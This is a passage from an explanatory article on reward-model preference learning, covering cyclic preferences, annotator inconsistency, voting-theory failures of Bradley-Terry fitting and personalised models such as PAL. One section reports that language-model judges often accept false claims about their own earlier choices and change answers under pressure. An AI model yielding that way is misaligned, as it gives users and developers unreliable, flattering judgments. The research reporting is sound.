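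Random error can make a person with consistent preferences give cyclic answers. Suppose the person whose true scores for 50, 200 and 800 words are 0, 2 and 1 is asked about each pair once. Their answers form a cycle if they get only the easiest pair (200 against 50) wrong, or only that pair right. Each of these outcomes has a probability of slightly over 6%, so a cycle occurs about 13% of the time.

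| Person | Chance of a cycle with one answer per pair | Chance of a cycle with the majority of 11 answers per pair |
|---|---|---|
| True scores of 0, 2 and 1 | 13% | 0.3% |
| Indifferent between all three | 25% | 25% |
| True cycle, with each option beating the next 73% of the time | 41% | 86% |

Sixteen options contain 560 groups of three, so a person with perfectly consistent scores can easily produce dozens of apparent cycles if asked about every pair once. Repeating the questions separates the first person from the third, but it doesn't separate either of them from the indifferent person, whose choices always give one option a narrow majority by chance. A developer also has to check that each majority is larger than chance would explain.

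### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence for cycles in individuals comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 paper *Intransitivity of Preferences*, which used five gambles. The first paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less than the one before, with a probability 1/24 higher, so the last paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Participants saw each probability as the shaded part of a circle, without a number, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay out.

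Tversky expected people to choose between neighbouring gambles by payoff and between the first and last by probability. They would then prefer the first gamble to the second, the second to the third and so on, but the last to the first. This pattern follows from a version of the rule that small differences don't count, and no single score can represent it. He selected eight students who had shown this tendency in a preliminary test and asked them about every pair 20 times. Most of them chose as he predicted, and their majority choices violated weak stochastic transitivity. Because he selected them for this tendency, the result doesn't show how common it is.

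In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober disputed this conclusion. They argued that a person can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever having cyclic preferences, because the person may rank the options differently at different times. For example, suppose someone holds each of the rankings a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b a third of the time. They choose a over b, b over c and c over a two-thirds of the time each, as in the example from Dong and colleagues, even though each ranking is consistent.

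Researchers can test this explanation. Any ranking of three options agrees with at most two of the three statements "a beats b", "b beats c" and "c beats a", so if a person switches between rankings, the probabilities of these three choices add up to at most 2. Three probabilities of 0.6 or 2/3 pass this test, but three of 0.73 add up to 2.19 and fail. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the datasets were consistent with a mixture of rankings.

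In a published comment the same year, Michael Birnbaum objected that such tests rely on choice proportions and treat the answers as independent. Someone who follows the cycle a, b, c on two days out of three and the reverse cycle on the third has cyclic preferences every day, but their proportions are again two-thirds each, so they pass the test. To distinguish them from the person with three rankings, researchers would have to look at the answers given in one sitting. Regenwetter and colleagues replied that this requires knowing which answers belong together. If the person with three rankings switches rankings during a sitting, their answers can form a cycle too.

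The two explanations have different consequences for a reward model. If a person's rankings change because their purpose changes, the developer can record the purpose and fit a consistent score for each one, but this won't remove a cycle that a person has for one fixed purpose. Tversky's experiment remains reasonable evidence that some people use a rule that produces cycles when differences are hard to see, but the dispute shows that a majority cycle alone isn't enough to identify such a person.

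### The same question on different days

How often people change their answers is easier to measure. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues measured this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), using the kidney-allocation task described earlier in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the 60 pairs in each session were repeats, with the patients and features in a new order on the screen. After excluding people who gave fewer than 300 answers, the researchers analysed responses from 19 people in Study One and 52 in Study Two.

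Stability was the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that matched their more frequent choice for that pair. A person who chose the same patient in 8 out of 10 repeats of a pair was 80% stable.

| Repeated pairs | Average stability in Study One | Average stability in Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Three pairs designed to be easy | 99.0% to 99.5% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Three pairs designed to be controversial | 89.7% to 95.3% | 85.8% to 87.9% |

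Only 5 of the 52 people in Study Two never changed an answer to a repeated pair. On the controversial pairs, individuals ranged from 50% to 100% stable. The measure slightly overstates stability. Someone who flipped a coin each time would average about 59% rather than 50% over the 20 repeats in Study Two, because one patient usually gets more of the flips by luck.

These reversals are compatible with a single score. If a person chooses one patient 86% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model represents this as a gap of 1.8 points. The model also predicts more reversals when the gap is small, which Boerstler and colleagues found. They fitted a linear score to each participant in Study Two, and for the controversial pairs, the size of the score gap had a correlation of 0.54 with stability. Part of that correlation may be automatic, since evenly split answers pull the two fitted scores together.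 Participants also took longer when they went against their usual choice. In one pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. This suggests that reversals come more from difficulty than from carelessness.

A second analysis might show that people change how they decide. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate linear model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In Study Two, two models of the same person agreed on 82.7% of pairs on average. Models of different people, each fitted to all of one person's sessions, agreed on 77.7%. For comparison, they simulated people who applied one fixed rule without error, and models fitted to their separate sessions agreed on 89.3%.

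Unlike real people, the simulated people made no mistakes. Noise in the answers would lower the agreement between sessions even if a person's true score never changed. A simulation with a fixed score and realistic noise would be a better comparison. The study shows that many hard choices are unreliable, but not that people's values change from day to day. It also doesn't show how often cycles occur, because the researchers measured reversals on individual pairs.

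### Annotators who do not notice a swap

People may also fail to notice when someone replaces the option they chose, which psychologists call choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with 50 online annotators and pairs of chatbot replies from the HH-RLHF dataset.

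Each annotator compared 20 pairs. After some choices, a new page showed the selected reply and asked for a reason. On four trials per person, the page showed the rejected reply instead. The annotators explicitly objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 annotators objected to none. One annotator chose a reply about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected reply as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors.

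The experiment is better evidence against relying on people's later explanations than against relying on their choices. The swap came after the choice, so an ordinary dataset would still contain the reply the annotator picked. The result also doesn't show that 91% of the choices were arbitrary. Nobody chose again between the same two replies, so the experiment didn't test whether the original preferences were stable. Some annotators probably noticed more than they said, since 40% showed some form of awareness and some of the reasons they gave fitted the reply they had originally chosen.

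Wu tested the effects on reward models in a separate experiment by reversing labels in the existing HH-RLHF data. Reversing a random 10% of the labels lowered the models' accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between chosen and rejected replies shrank faster. It halved at about 16% wrong labels for a model with 86 million parameters and at about 33% for a model with 2 billion.

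This pattern follows from the Bradley-Terry model. Random reversals move every choice probability towards one half, but the more popular reply stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. With 16.3% of labels reversed, a true reward gap of 2 points appears as 1.1, and a true gap of 4 appears as 1.5. Accuracy barely changes because the replies are still ranked in the same order.

Errors do more damage when they are concentrated on close pairs. Wu reversed the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, which almost destroyed the signal in both models. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left the signal largely intact. The reversals Boerstler and colleagues observed also cluster on close decisions, but a person who hesitates between two patients sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. Wu's procedure gave every close pair the wrong label, so it represents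 a consistent bias in hard cases rather than ordinary hesitation.

### Language models that act as judges

Developers often replace human annotators with language models, whose choices are inconsistent in their own ways. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. To test whether one ranking with independent noise could explain the answers, they measured how badly the answers violated strong stochastic transitivity.

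For nearly all combinations of model and task, the violations were larger than such noise would produce. They remained significant when the researchers held the prompt's wording and the order of the options fixed. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture, in which each answer comes from one of several sets of scores, chosen at random. Regenwetter and colleagues similarly explained people's inconsistent answers as coming from several consistent rankings. The mixture predicted new answers better than a single Bradley-Terry model. The number of rankings required varied widely. In the moral dilemmas, it was one for Gemma 4 31B and nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Violations could also have other causes, such as comparing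 options on several dimensions or noise that is correlated between options.

Wu also tested language models for choice blindness. When told calmly that they had chosen the other reply, nine of fifteen models accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases. But their earlier answers, including the reasons, were still in the conversation. When the first answer contained only a label, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim in 52% of cases instead of 1.5%. Under open pressure to reconsider, the median model changed its answer 91% of the time. These results matter for any reward model trained on language models' judgments, though they are not evidence about people.

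### A score for each pair

If cycles are real, a developer can drop the requirement that each option has one score. The simplest alternative is a network that takes both replies as input and predicts which one wins. This network can represent any cycle, but comparing every pair among 64 replies takes 2,016 predictions, and each prediction can depend on the input order of the two replies.

The general preference model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose, avoids both problems. It gives each reply a short list of numbers instead of a single score. In the smallest version, reply i has two coordinates, xᵢ and yᵢ, and the log-odds that it beats reply j are

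s(i, j) = xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ.

The logistic function turns s into a probability. Swapping the two replies changes the sign of s, which makes s skew-symmetric, so the predictions for the two orders always add up to 1.

To see how a cycle can arise, place reply a at (1, 0), b at (0, 1) and c at (−1, −1).

| Pair | Calculation | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a beats b | 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
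| b beats c | 0 × (−1) − 1 × (−1) | 1 | 0.73 |
| c beats a | (−1) × 0 − (−1) × 1 | 1 | 0.73 |

The Bradley-Terry model is the special case where every reply's second coordinate is 1, which reduces the formula to a difference between scores, xᵢ − xⱼ. Larger versions use several pairs of coordinates and add up the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough coordinates, these versions can reproduce any set of pairwise probabilities for a finite number of replies. Comparing 64 replies takes 64 runs of the network, followed by simple multiplications.

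A system trained on such a model needs a new goal, because a cycle has no best option. Zhang and colleagues describe methods that look for the mix of replies with the best win rate against its strongest opponent. If the system in the example always writes a, an opponent that always writes c wins 73% of the time. If the system instead writes each of the three replies a third of the time, no opponent wins more than half the time. However, a user may not want random variation between three replies, especially if the cycle comes from a rule they would reject on reflection.

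There is little evidence of a benefit on human preferences. Zhang and colleagues report that their model was nearly perfectly accurate on a dataset of cyclic preferences that they constructed, while the Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing. This shows that their model can learn a cycle when the data contain one. They also report better results than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, but a later comparison on RewardBench's successor found almost no difference.

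### Separating the ranking from the cycle

That comparison is in Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, which also identifies a weakness of the general preference model. With two coordinates, the model can't represent a cycle together with a fourth reply that beats all three. In the example above, the coordinates of a, b and c add up to (0, 0), so the log-odds of any fourth reply against the three add up to zero, and it can't beat all of them. More coordinates solve the problem for some cycles, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of coordinates, other cycles still have it.

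Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score r to the cyclic part:

s(i, j) = rᵢ − rⱼ + (cyclic part).

If a, b and c each score 0 and the fourth reply scores 3 and has no cyclic part, the fourth reply beats each of them 95% of the time, and a, b and c still form a cycle. In tests on synthetic preferences with this structure, the hybrid learned faster and reached higher accuracy than the general preference model.

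The results are less clear on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best replies to a prompt. Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on the same public dataset, starting from two language models.

| Reward model | Average accuracy with Gemma-2B | Average accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General preference model, 2 coordinates | 55.32% | 70.08% |
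| General preference model, 4 coordinates | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Hybrid, score plus 2 coordinates | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Hybrid, score plus 4 coordinates | 57.12% | 70.67% |

The hybrid was slightly ahead with both language models. With Llama and four coordinates, removing one of the hybrid's constraints raised its accuracy by 0.58 points, about the same as its lead over Bradley-Terry. In the category for questions with several equally good answers, the hybrid's one-point lead with Llama is about one question in a hundred. The benchmark also doesn't test for cycles, since a score can always rank good answers above bad ones. The gains could come from the extra parameters or the limits on the scores.

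Huang and colleagues also used the models to train chatbots. On one set of difficult prompts, the hybrid with their new training method won 46.8% of comparisons, and Bradley-Terry with an older method won 40.9%. The training method changed along with the preference model, and a language model judged the results, so the difference doesn't measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

Okahara and colleagues split preferences in a similar way, but they do so to measure the cycle. They start from the log-odds for every pair. With three options, the cyclic part of each pair's log-odds is one-third of the sum around the loop. Suppose the log-odds are 2 for a over b, 1 for b over c and 0 for c over a. The sum is 3, so the cyclic part is 1 for each pair. Subtracting it leaves 1 for a over b, 0 for b over c and −1 for c over a. Scores of 1 for a, 0 for b and 0 for c match these numbers exactly.

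An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to the same probabilities gives scores of about 0.86, 0.11 and 0. It ranks b slightly above c, although the two are tied once the cycle is removed. Okahara and colleagues point out that this distortion occurs even when all pairs are equally common, because the logistic function transforms the log-odds nonlinearly before the fit averages them.

Pairwise preferences can always be split into a ranking and a cyclic part, but estimating both takes a lot of data. With 16 options, the ranking has 15 unknowns and the cyclic part has 105. Okahara and colleagues therefore assume that most of the cyclic part is close to zero unless there is clear evidence otherwise. They applied the method to records of dominance contests between animals. Using it on one person's repeated choices would show how much of the inconsistency no score could fit, which would be more useful to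 a developer than a one-point gain in benchmark accuracy.

### Treating inconsistency as error

Alternatively, the developer can keep the single score and treat inconsistent answers as mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, they average out. When a person picks the same patient 86% of the time, the majority of three answers matches their usual choice about 95% of the time. The developer doesn't have to repeat questions, because fitting one score to many different pairs also averages out the mistakes. Repeated questions are mainly useful for checking whether the mistakes are independent.

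Mistakes that always go in the same direction don't average out, but better questions might prevent them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit the formula that a reward-learning program assumes. Participants compared short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost 1 point for every move, gained 1 for a coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Under one formula, people prefer the path that has collected more points so far. Under the other, they prefer the path with better decisions, so they may choose a path that heads for the goal over one that stops for a coin.

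The researchers tried three methods and compared each with a control group.

| Method | People in each group | Did choices move towards the intended formula? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant number for each path | 39 to 43 | Yes, for both formulas |
| Teaching people to use the formula | 10 | Yes, for both formulas |
| Teaching it in one game and testing in another | 10 | Yes for points so far, no for better decisions |
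| Changing only the question | 9 | Yes for points so far, no significant change for better decisions |

The first method isn't practical, because the developer would already have to know the person's reward function. Teaching is practical but demanding. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the second formula didn't carry over to a new game because learning it had tired people. Changing the question takes the least effort. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" had a small but significant effect. In a further experiment with random events, however, one reworded question significantly moved people towards a formula that the researchers hadn't intended.

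When people's choices agreed more closely with a formula, the learned rewards were usually better, but not always. People who learned to count the points earned so far followed that formula closely, yet a program that assumed it learned worse rewards from their choices than from the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the formula itself, which can leave the reward poorly determined even when people follow it.

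These experiments support the view that part of the inconsistency comes from how developers ask the questions. They don't show that training removes cycles or makes answers more stable over time, because the researchers measured neither. The participants had also learned the correct reward function beforehand, so there was a right answer that training could help them give. For questions such as who should get a kidney, a developer who trains people to add up weighted features may get consistent answers even from someone who believes that small differences shouldn't count.

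A more neutral method is to show a person the three pairs that form a cycle and ask them to choose again. If they change one answer, a score can fit the result. If they keep all three, the developer has found a preference that a score can't represent. The person should see both options in each pair, since Wu's annotators readily defended choices they had never made when they were shown only one of the two options.

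## Pooling choices from people with different best values

Developers usually train one reward model on the choices of many people. Even if each person is perfectly consistent and has one best reply length, the pooled choices may not fit a single best length. They can produce a score with two peaks, or a flat score that doesn't show which lengths people prefer.

### Adding up single-peaked scores

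Suppose a developer knew each person's score and averaged them. If every score is a quadratic with the same curvature, −c(x − p)², the average is also a quadratic, and it peaks at the mean of people's best values. More generally, an average of concave curves never has two separate peaks. The slope of a concave curve never increases from left to right, so the slope of the average never increases either. Once the average score starts to fall, it can't rise again.

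A bell-shaped curve is concave only near its top, so the average of two such curves can have two peaks. If two people with best values p and q have scores exp(−(x − p)²/(2w²)) and exp(−(x − q)²/(2w²)), their average has two peaks whenever p and q are more than 2w apart. For example, if each fourfold increase in length counts as one unit, best lengths of 50 and 800 words are 2 units apart, and the average has two peaks when w is less than 1.

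| Width w of each person's curve | Average score at 50 words | At 200 words | At 800 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

With wide curves, 200 words is a good compromise. With narrow ones, it is the worst of the three lengths.

Pooled choices may not reveal whether a middle value is a good compromise. Suppose a reply can contain 0, 5 or 10 worked examples. Half of the people rank 0 over 5 over 10, and the other half rank 10 over 5 over 0. If nobody makes mistakes, every pair splits evenly, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three options the same score. Wide and narrow curves both produce these rankings, so the choices don't show whether 5 examples would be a good compromise.

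Mistakes restore some of that information. Suppose people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model, the first group's scores are 0, −1 and −4, and the second group's are −4, −1 and 0. Then people choose 5 examples over 0 in 61% of the pooled choices between them, and the fitted score has a peak in the middle. If the first group's scores are instead 0, −3 and −4, and the second group's are still the reverse, that share is 39% and the fitted score has a dip in the middle.

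### Majorities and the median person

A developer who can't average scores could look for an option that beats every other option in a majority vote. Black proved in 1948 that such an option exists when an odd number of people each have a strict ranking and all the rankings are single-peaked on the same axis. Majority preferences then contain no cycles. If we line people up along the axis by their best option, the winner is the best option of the person in the middle.

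To see why, suppose five people have best lengths of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words. In a vote between 200 words and any longer length, the three people whose best length is 200 or less all choose 200, because they like lengths beyond 200 less and less. In a vote between 200 words and any shorter length, the three people whose best length is 200 or more also choose 200.

Majority preferences cannot form a cycle here because nobody with a single-peaked ranking puts the middle of three options last. Anyone who prefers the left option to the middle one must therefore rank the right option last. If a majority prefers left to middle, the same majority prefers both to the right option, which rules out a cycle. The same argument applies in reverse if a majority prefers right to middle, and every cycle of three options includes one of these two preferences. Longer cycles are also impossible because,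 without ties, any longer majority cycle implies a cycle of three.

So a majority cycle requires someone who puts the middle option last. Here is the simplest case.

| Person | Best | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 words | 200 words | 800 words |
| Bob | 200 words | 800 words | 50 words |
| Carla | 800 words | 50 words | 200 words |

Two of the three people prefer 50 words to 200, two prefer 200 to 800, and two prefer 800 to 50. Carla ranks the middle length last, as many respondents in Egan's surveys did with the status quo. Reordering the axis wouldn't help, because whichever length was in the middle would be someone's last choice.

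Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe this pattern, known as the Condorcet paradox, in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They also cite a result that, with just three annotators, the probability of a majority cycle approaches 1 as the number of replies grows. This can't happen if the annotators' rankings are all single-peaked on one axis, so the result must allow for much more varied rankings.

Black's guarantee also requires a single axis. Three options could lie at the corners of a triangle, with one person's ideal point near each corner, slightly towards the next corner clockwise. If each person ranks the options by distance from their own ideal point, the three rankings form the same cycle as those of Ana, Bob and Carla.

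### The fitted score ranks options by average wins

Even when a median option exists, a fitted reward model may not give it the highest score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average share of choices an option wins against the others. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs that appear equally often, and a model that can score each option independently.

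At the best fit, the upward and downward pushes on each option's score balance, so its predicted average win rate over its opponents equals its observed average win rate. Options with higher scores have higher predicted average win rates, so the scores rank the options in the same order as the observed averages.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. If we replace the colours with reply lengths, two people prefer 200 words to 50 and 50 to 800, and the other three prefer 800 words to 200 and 200 to 50. All five rankings are single-peaked, and the median person likes 800 words best.

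| Length | Wins against 50 words | Against 200 | Against 800 | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | | 0% | 40% | 20% | 0 |
| 200 words | 100% | | 40% | 70% | 1.55 |
| 800 words | 60% | 60% | | 60% | 1.24 |

The fit ranks 200 words first, although three of the five people like 800 best. It predicts that 200 beats 800 in 58% of choices, but the true figure is 40%. The 50-word reply is nobody's favourite, but it causes this reversal because it loses to 200 words every time and to 800 words only 60% of the time. The fit would rank 800 first if people compared only 200 and 800 words, or if all three lengths stayed in the data but more than half of the comparisons were between 200 and 800.

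Even when everyone's preferences are single-peaked, the median option can get a lower fitted score than the options on either side of it. Suppose 50 people rank five lengths, in words, in the order 100, 50, 200, 400, 800, another 50 rank them 400, 800, 200, 100, 50, and one more person likes 200 best. The median length is 200 words, and it beats each of the others by only 51 votes to 50. But at least 100 of the 101 people prefer 100 words to 50, and at least 100 prefer 400 words to 800. These large margins raise the fitted scores of 100 and 400 words about 0.4 points above that of 200, so the fitted score has two peaks.

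The majority's choice may not be better. In the five-person example, 200 words is nobody's last choice, while two people like 800 least. If each step down a ranking lowered everyone's score by the same amount, 200 words would have the highest average score. The Borda count is a defensible voting rule, but a developer who uses it without realising it may believe the reward model represents the typical person.

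### Unrecorded context

Siththaranjan and colleagues apply their theorem to any unrecorded information that affects choices, such as the annotator's identity or the purpose behind a prompt. They call this information hidden context. They describe a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on users' choices learns to give higher scores to answers that omit the grant.

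Suppose 80% of users have a high income and lose 1 point from seeing the information, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Including it raises the average score by 1.2 points. But if people choose without errors, 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out, so the fitted score is lower when it is included. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression would converge to the average score if people gave numerical ratings. The information about preference strength is therefore lost because people give choices instead of ratings.

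Annotators can also have a reason to lie. In the five-person example, the three people who like 800 words best could falsely rank 200 words last. The average win rates would then be 60% for 800 words, 50% for 50 words and 40% for 200 words, so the fit would rank their favourite first. Because the false rankings put the middle length last, a developer checking for single-peaked preferences would wrongly conclude that most of the five people have preferences with two peaks.

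As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to estimate a distribution of scores for each reply instead of one number. They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The estimated distributions showed where the two goals conflict. Penalising replies with widely spread scores greatly reduced how often the model preferred replies produced by getting around a chatbot's safeguards. A developer can tell from the spread that something is missing from the inputs, but not which people want which reply.

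### Tests borrowed from voting theory

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that when a reward model's score is a weighted sum of features, Bradley-Terry fitting can fail two standard requirements for voting rules, as can minimising any other loss from a broad class of convex functions. The first requirement, Pareto optimality, is that if everyone prefers a to b, the model ranks a above b. The second, pairwise majority consistency, is that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model can represent that ranking, the model returns it.

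The following example shows that it is possible to fail the first requirement, though this seems almost impossible. Its numbers fit their construction. Suppose 70% of people value a reply's detail at 1 point per unit and its citations at 3 points per unit. The other 30% lose 1 point per unit of detail and don't care about citations. There are three main replies and a slightly altered copy of each.

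| Reply | Detail | Citations | Altered copy (detail, citations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1.9, 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.9, 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −0.1, 0.05 |

Everyone prefers the altered copy of C to C. The majority gains more from the citations than it loses from the missing detail, and the minority prefers less detail. But if people choose without errors and all pairs are equally common, the fitted weights are about 0.53 for detail and 0.09 for citations, so the copy scores about 0.05 points lower than C.

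The fit undervalues citations because of how the win rates compare. A differs from B only in having more detail, and it wins 70% of the time. B has both more detail and more citations than C, but it also wins 70% of the time. The win rate can't go above 70% however much the majority cares, so citations seem to add almost nothing.

Giving each reply a free score would fix this failure, since the Borda count always ranks an option above another that everyone likes less. The second failure would remain. In the five-person example, free scores still rank 200 first, although the ranking 800, 200, 50 agrees with the majority on every pair.

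Ge and colleagues also try fitting the majority's choice on each pair instead of individual choices. This satisfies majority consistency, but they prove that no linear method that uses only majority preferences can guarantee Pareto optimality. They satisfy both requirements with a method that builds the ranking from each option's number of majority wins and never contradicts a unanimous preference.

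### When the fit does find the majority winner

Xiao and colleagues argue that these failures matter less in practice because developers usually pay for only one label per pair. If every pair of replies to a prompt has exactly one label, a reply's average win rate is its number of wins divided by its number of opponents. A reply that beats all others in the labels then gets the highest score. If a full ranking agrees with every label, the scores put the replies in that same order.

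However, the theorem concerns the recorded labels, and one label is a poor guide to what a majority of the population prefers. Suppose the developer in the five-person example asks a randomly chosen person about each pair. Then 800 words wins with probability 36% and 200 words with probability 40%. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three lengths get the same score. If one person instead labels all three pairs, that person's favourite wins.

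A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If thousands of prompts involve the same choice between a short and a long reply, the training data in effect contains many labels for similar pairs, and the model's score for length probably moves back towards the Borda ranking.

When developers do collect several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing each pair's labels with the majority's choice and fitting the score to those choices. This ranks options by their number of majority wins, which is known as Copeland's rule. In the five-person example, 800 words wins twice, 200 words once and 50 words never, so the fit ranks 800 words, the median person's favourite, first. The method needs enough labels to identify each majority. With a 60–40 split in the population, the majority of 11 random labels matches the population's majority only about 75% of the time.

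Maura-Rivero and colleagues instead recommend the goal described earlier for cyclic preferences, a mix of replies that no other mix beats on average. When one option beats all others, as 800 words does here, a system that meets this goal always chooses it.

All of these methods still give every user the same reply, or the same mix of replies. Whichever voting rule selects 800 words, two of the five people get the length they like least. If the system can tell users apart, it can give them different replies and doesn't need to settle their disagreement.

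### PAL: one ideal point per person

PAL is a reward model that learns a separate score for each person without starting from scratch each time. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. The first uses ideal points.

1. A pretrained language model converts the prompt and the reply into an embedding x.
2. A small network f, the same for everyone, maps embeddings into a space where distance should reflect how different two replies seem to people.
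3. The model learns K prototypes p₁, …, p_K, each of which is the ideal point of an imaginary person.
4. Each real person i gets K weights that are at least zero and sum to 1. Their ideal point is the weighted average a = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K.
5. The person's score for a reply is −|f(x) − f(a)|², and the choice probability depends on the difference between two scores.

Training adjusts the network, the prototypes and each person's weights together to predict the recorded choices, so the developer needs to know which answers came from the same person. For a new person, the developer keeps the network and prototypes fixed and fits only that person's weights.

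Suppose length is the only feature, f leaves it unchanged, and the two prototypes are 50 and 800 words. Someone with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 then likes 400 words best, because PAL averages the lengths on a logarithmic scale. With two prototypes, a new person adds only one unknown. But no weights can represent someone who likes 1,600 words best, and Chen and colleagues list such people as a limitation. Equal weights also can't represent someone who likes both 50 and 800 words, because the average is 200 words, the length that person likes least. The shared network could place 50 and 800 words close together, but it would do so for everyone.

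In the second version, PAL-B, each prototype is a function that turns the prompt into a preferred direction. A reply scores highly if its embedding points the same way as the person's weighted average of those directions. PAL-B can therefore represent someone who wants short answers to some questions and long answers to others.

The prototypes also reduce the number of answers needed from each person. In *One for All*, each person's ideal point can be anywhere, and the number of answers needed per person grows with the number of features. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a version of PAL with a linear network and enough people, this number grows only with the number of prototypes. As we saw earlier, a few answers per person can reveal nothing about a shared distance if each ideal point can be anywhere. PAL restricts the ideal points by building them all from the same few prototypes.

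### How well PAL predicts people's choices

Chen and colleagues' main test uses pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The labels follow a rule under which a majority of annotators prefers the longer summary and a minority prefers the shorter one. The methods compared include standard direct preference optimisation (DPO) and P-DPO, a personalised version of it.

| Model | Accuracy for people in the training data | Accuracy for new people |
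|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, individual version | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| P-DPO, five clusters | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL-B, language model left unchanged | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| PAL-B, language model retrained | 92.8% | 91.6% |

PAL leads P-DPO by 36 percentage points on new people. PAL used 10 answers from each new person, while Chen and colleagues describe P-DPO as treating all new people alike. Most of the gap therefore probably reflects whether a method uses a new person's answers, rather than how well it does so. For people in the training data, both methods learn about individuals, and PAL's lead is 1.7 points.

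The test is also easy for personalisation because there are only two groups, both with monotone preferences, so a developer could sort people by asking whether they like long summaries. Nobody in the data prefers a middle length, so their choices can be modelled without an ideal point, and the test can't show whether PAL would find one.

On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between AI-generated images, PAL-B reached 70.5% accuracy on test pairs that didn't overlap with earlier training data. PickScore, an existing reward model about 150 times larger, reached 68.0%. However, Chen and colleagues say that PAL beats PickScore even with a single prototype, so the gain doesn't come from differences between people. They suspect that strict annotation instructions made the choices uniform. In an earlier edition of the same data, the ideal-point version reached 69.3%, below PAL-B's 71.1%.

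To create disagreement, they added colour filters to some of the images and relabelled the choices so that one group preferred red tones and the other blue. With equal numbers of filtered and original pairs, PAL reached 95.2% accuracy, while a model that gave each image the same score for everyone reached 75.4%. In simulations where people had different ideal points, using several prototypes raised accuracy by 7%.

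These results come from PAL's own developers, and the largest gains are on data with artificial groups. The results are good evidence that a shared model with a few weights per person can separate groups that clearly disagree. Most datasets make it hard to tell whether real annotators form such groups.

### What anonymous comparisons cannot identify

If a dataset doesn't record who gave each answer, a developer may not be able to tell whether people disagree at all. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) analyses a single pair of replies that splits people evenly. At least three situations produce this split.

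| Situation | How often two different people disagree | How often one person's two answers disagree | Share who would pick "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always choose the first reply, half the second | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires a choice | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The right response differs in each case. In the first, the developer can average out the noise. In the second, personalisation would help. In the third, the developer should ask for more information or treat the replies as equal. Anonymous choices look identical in all three cases, however many the developer collects. In synthetic tests by Saravanan and colleagues, a rule that used only 512 anonymous labels per pair did little better than chance at picking the right response.

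Asking the same people twice separates the second situation from the others, and offering a "no preference" button separates the third. In general, the rate at which two people disagree with each other, minus the rate at which one person's two answers differ, measures how much of the disagreement is stable. This assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first. Someone who remembers a random answer and repeats it will appear to have a firm preference.

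Choices over many pairs can reveal more than choices over one pair. Suppose the population has exactly two types, each following the Bradley-Terry model. With four options, there are 7 unknowns (three score gaps for each type and the share of the first type) but only 6 pairs, while five options give 9 unknowns and 10 pairs. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that with five or more options, the exact pairwise probabilities almost always determine both types' score gaps and shares, even if every answer is anonymous.

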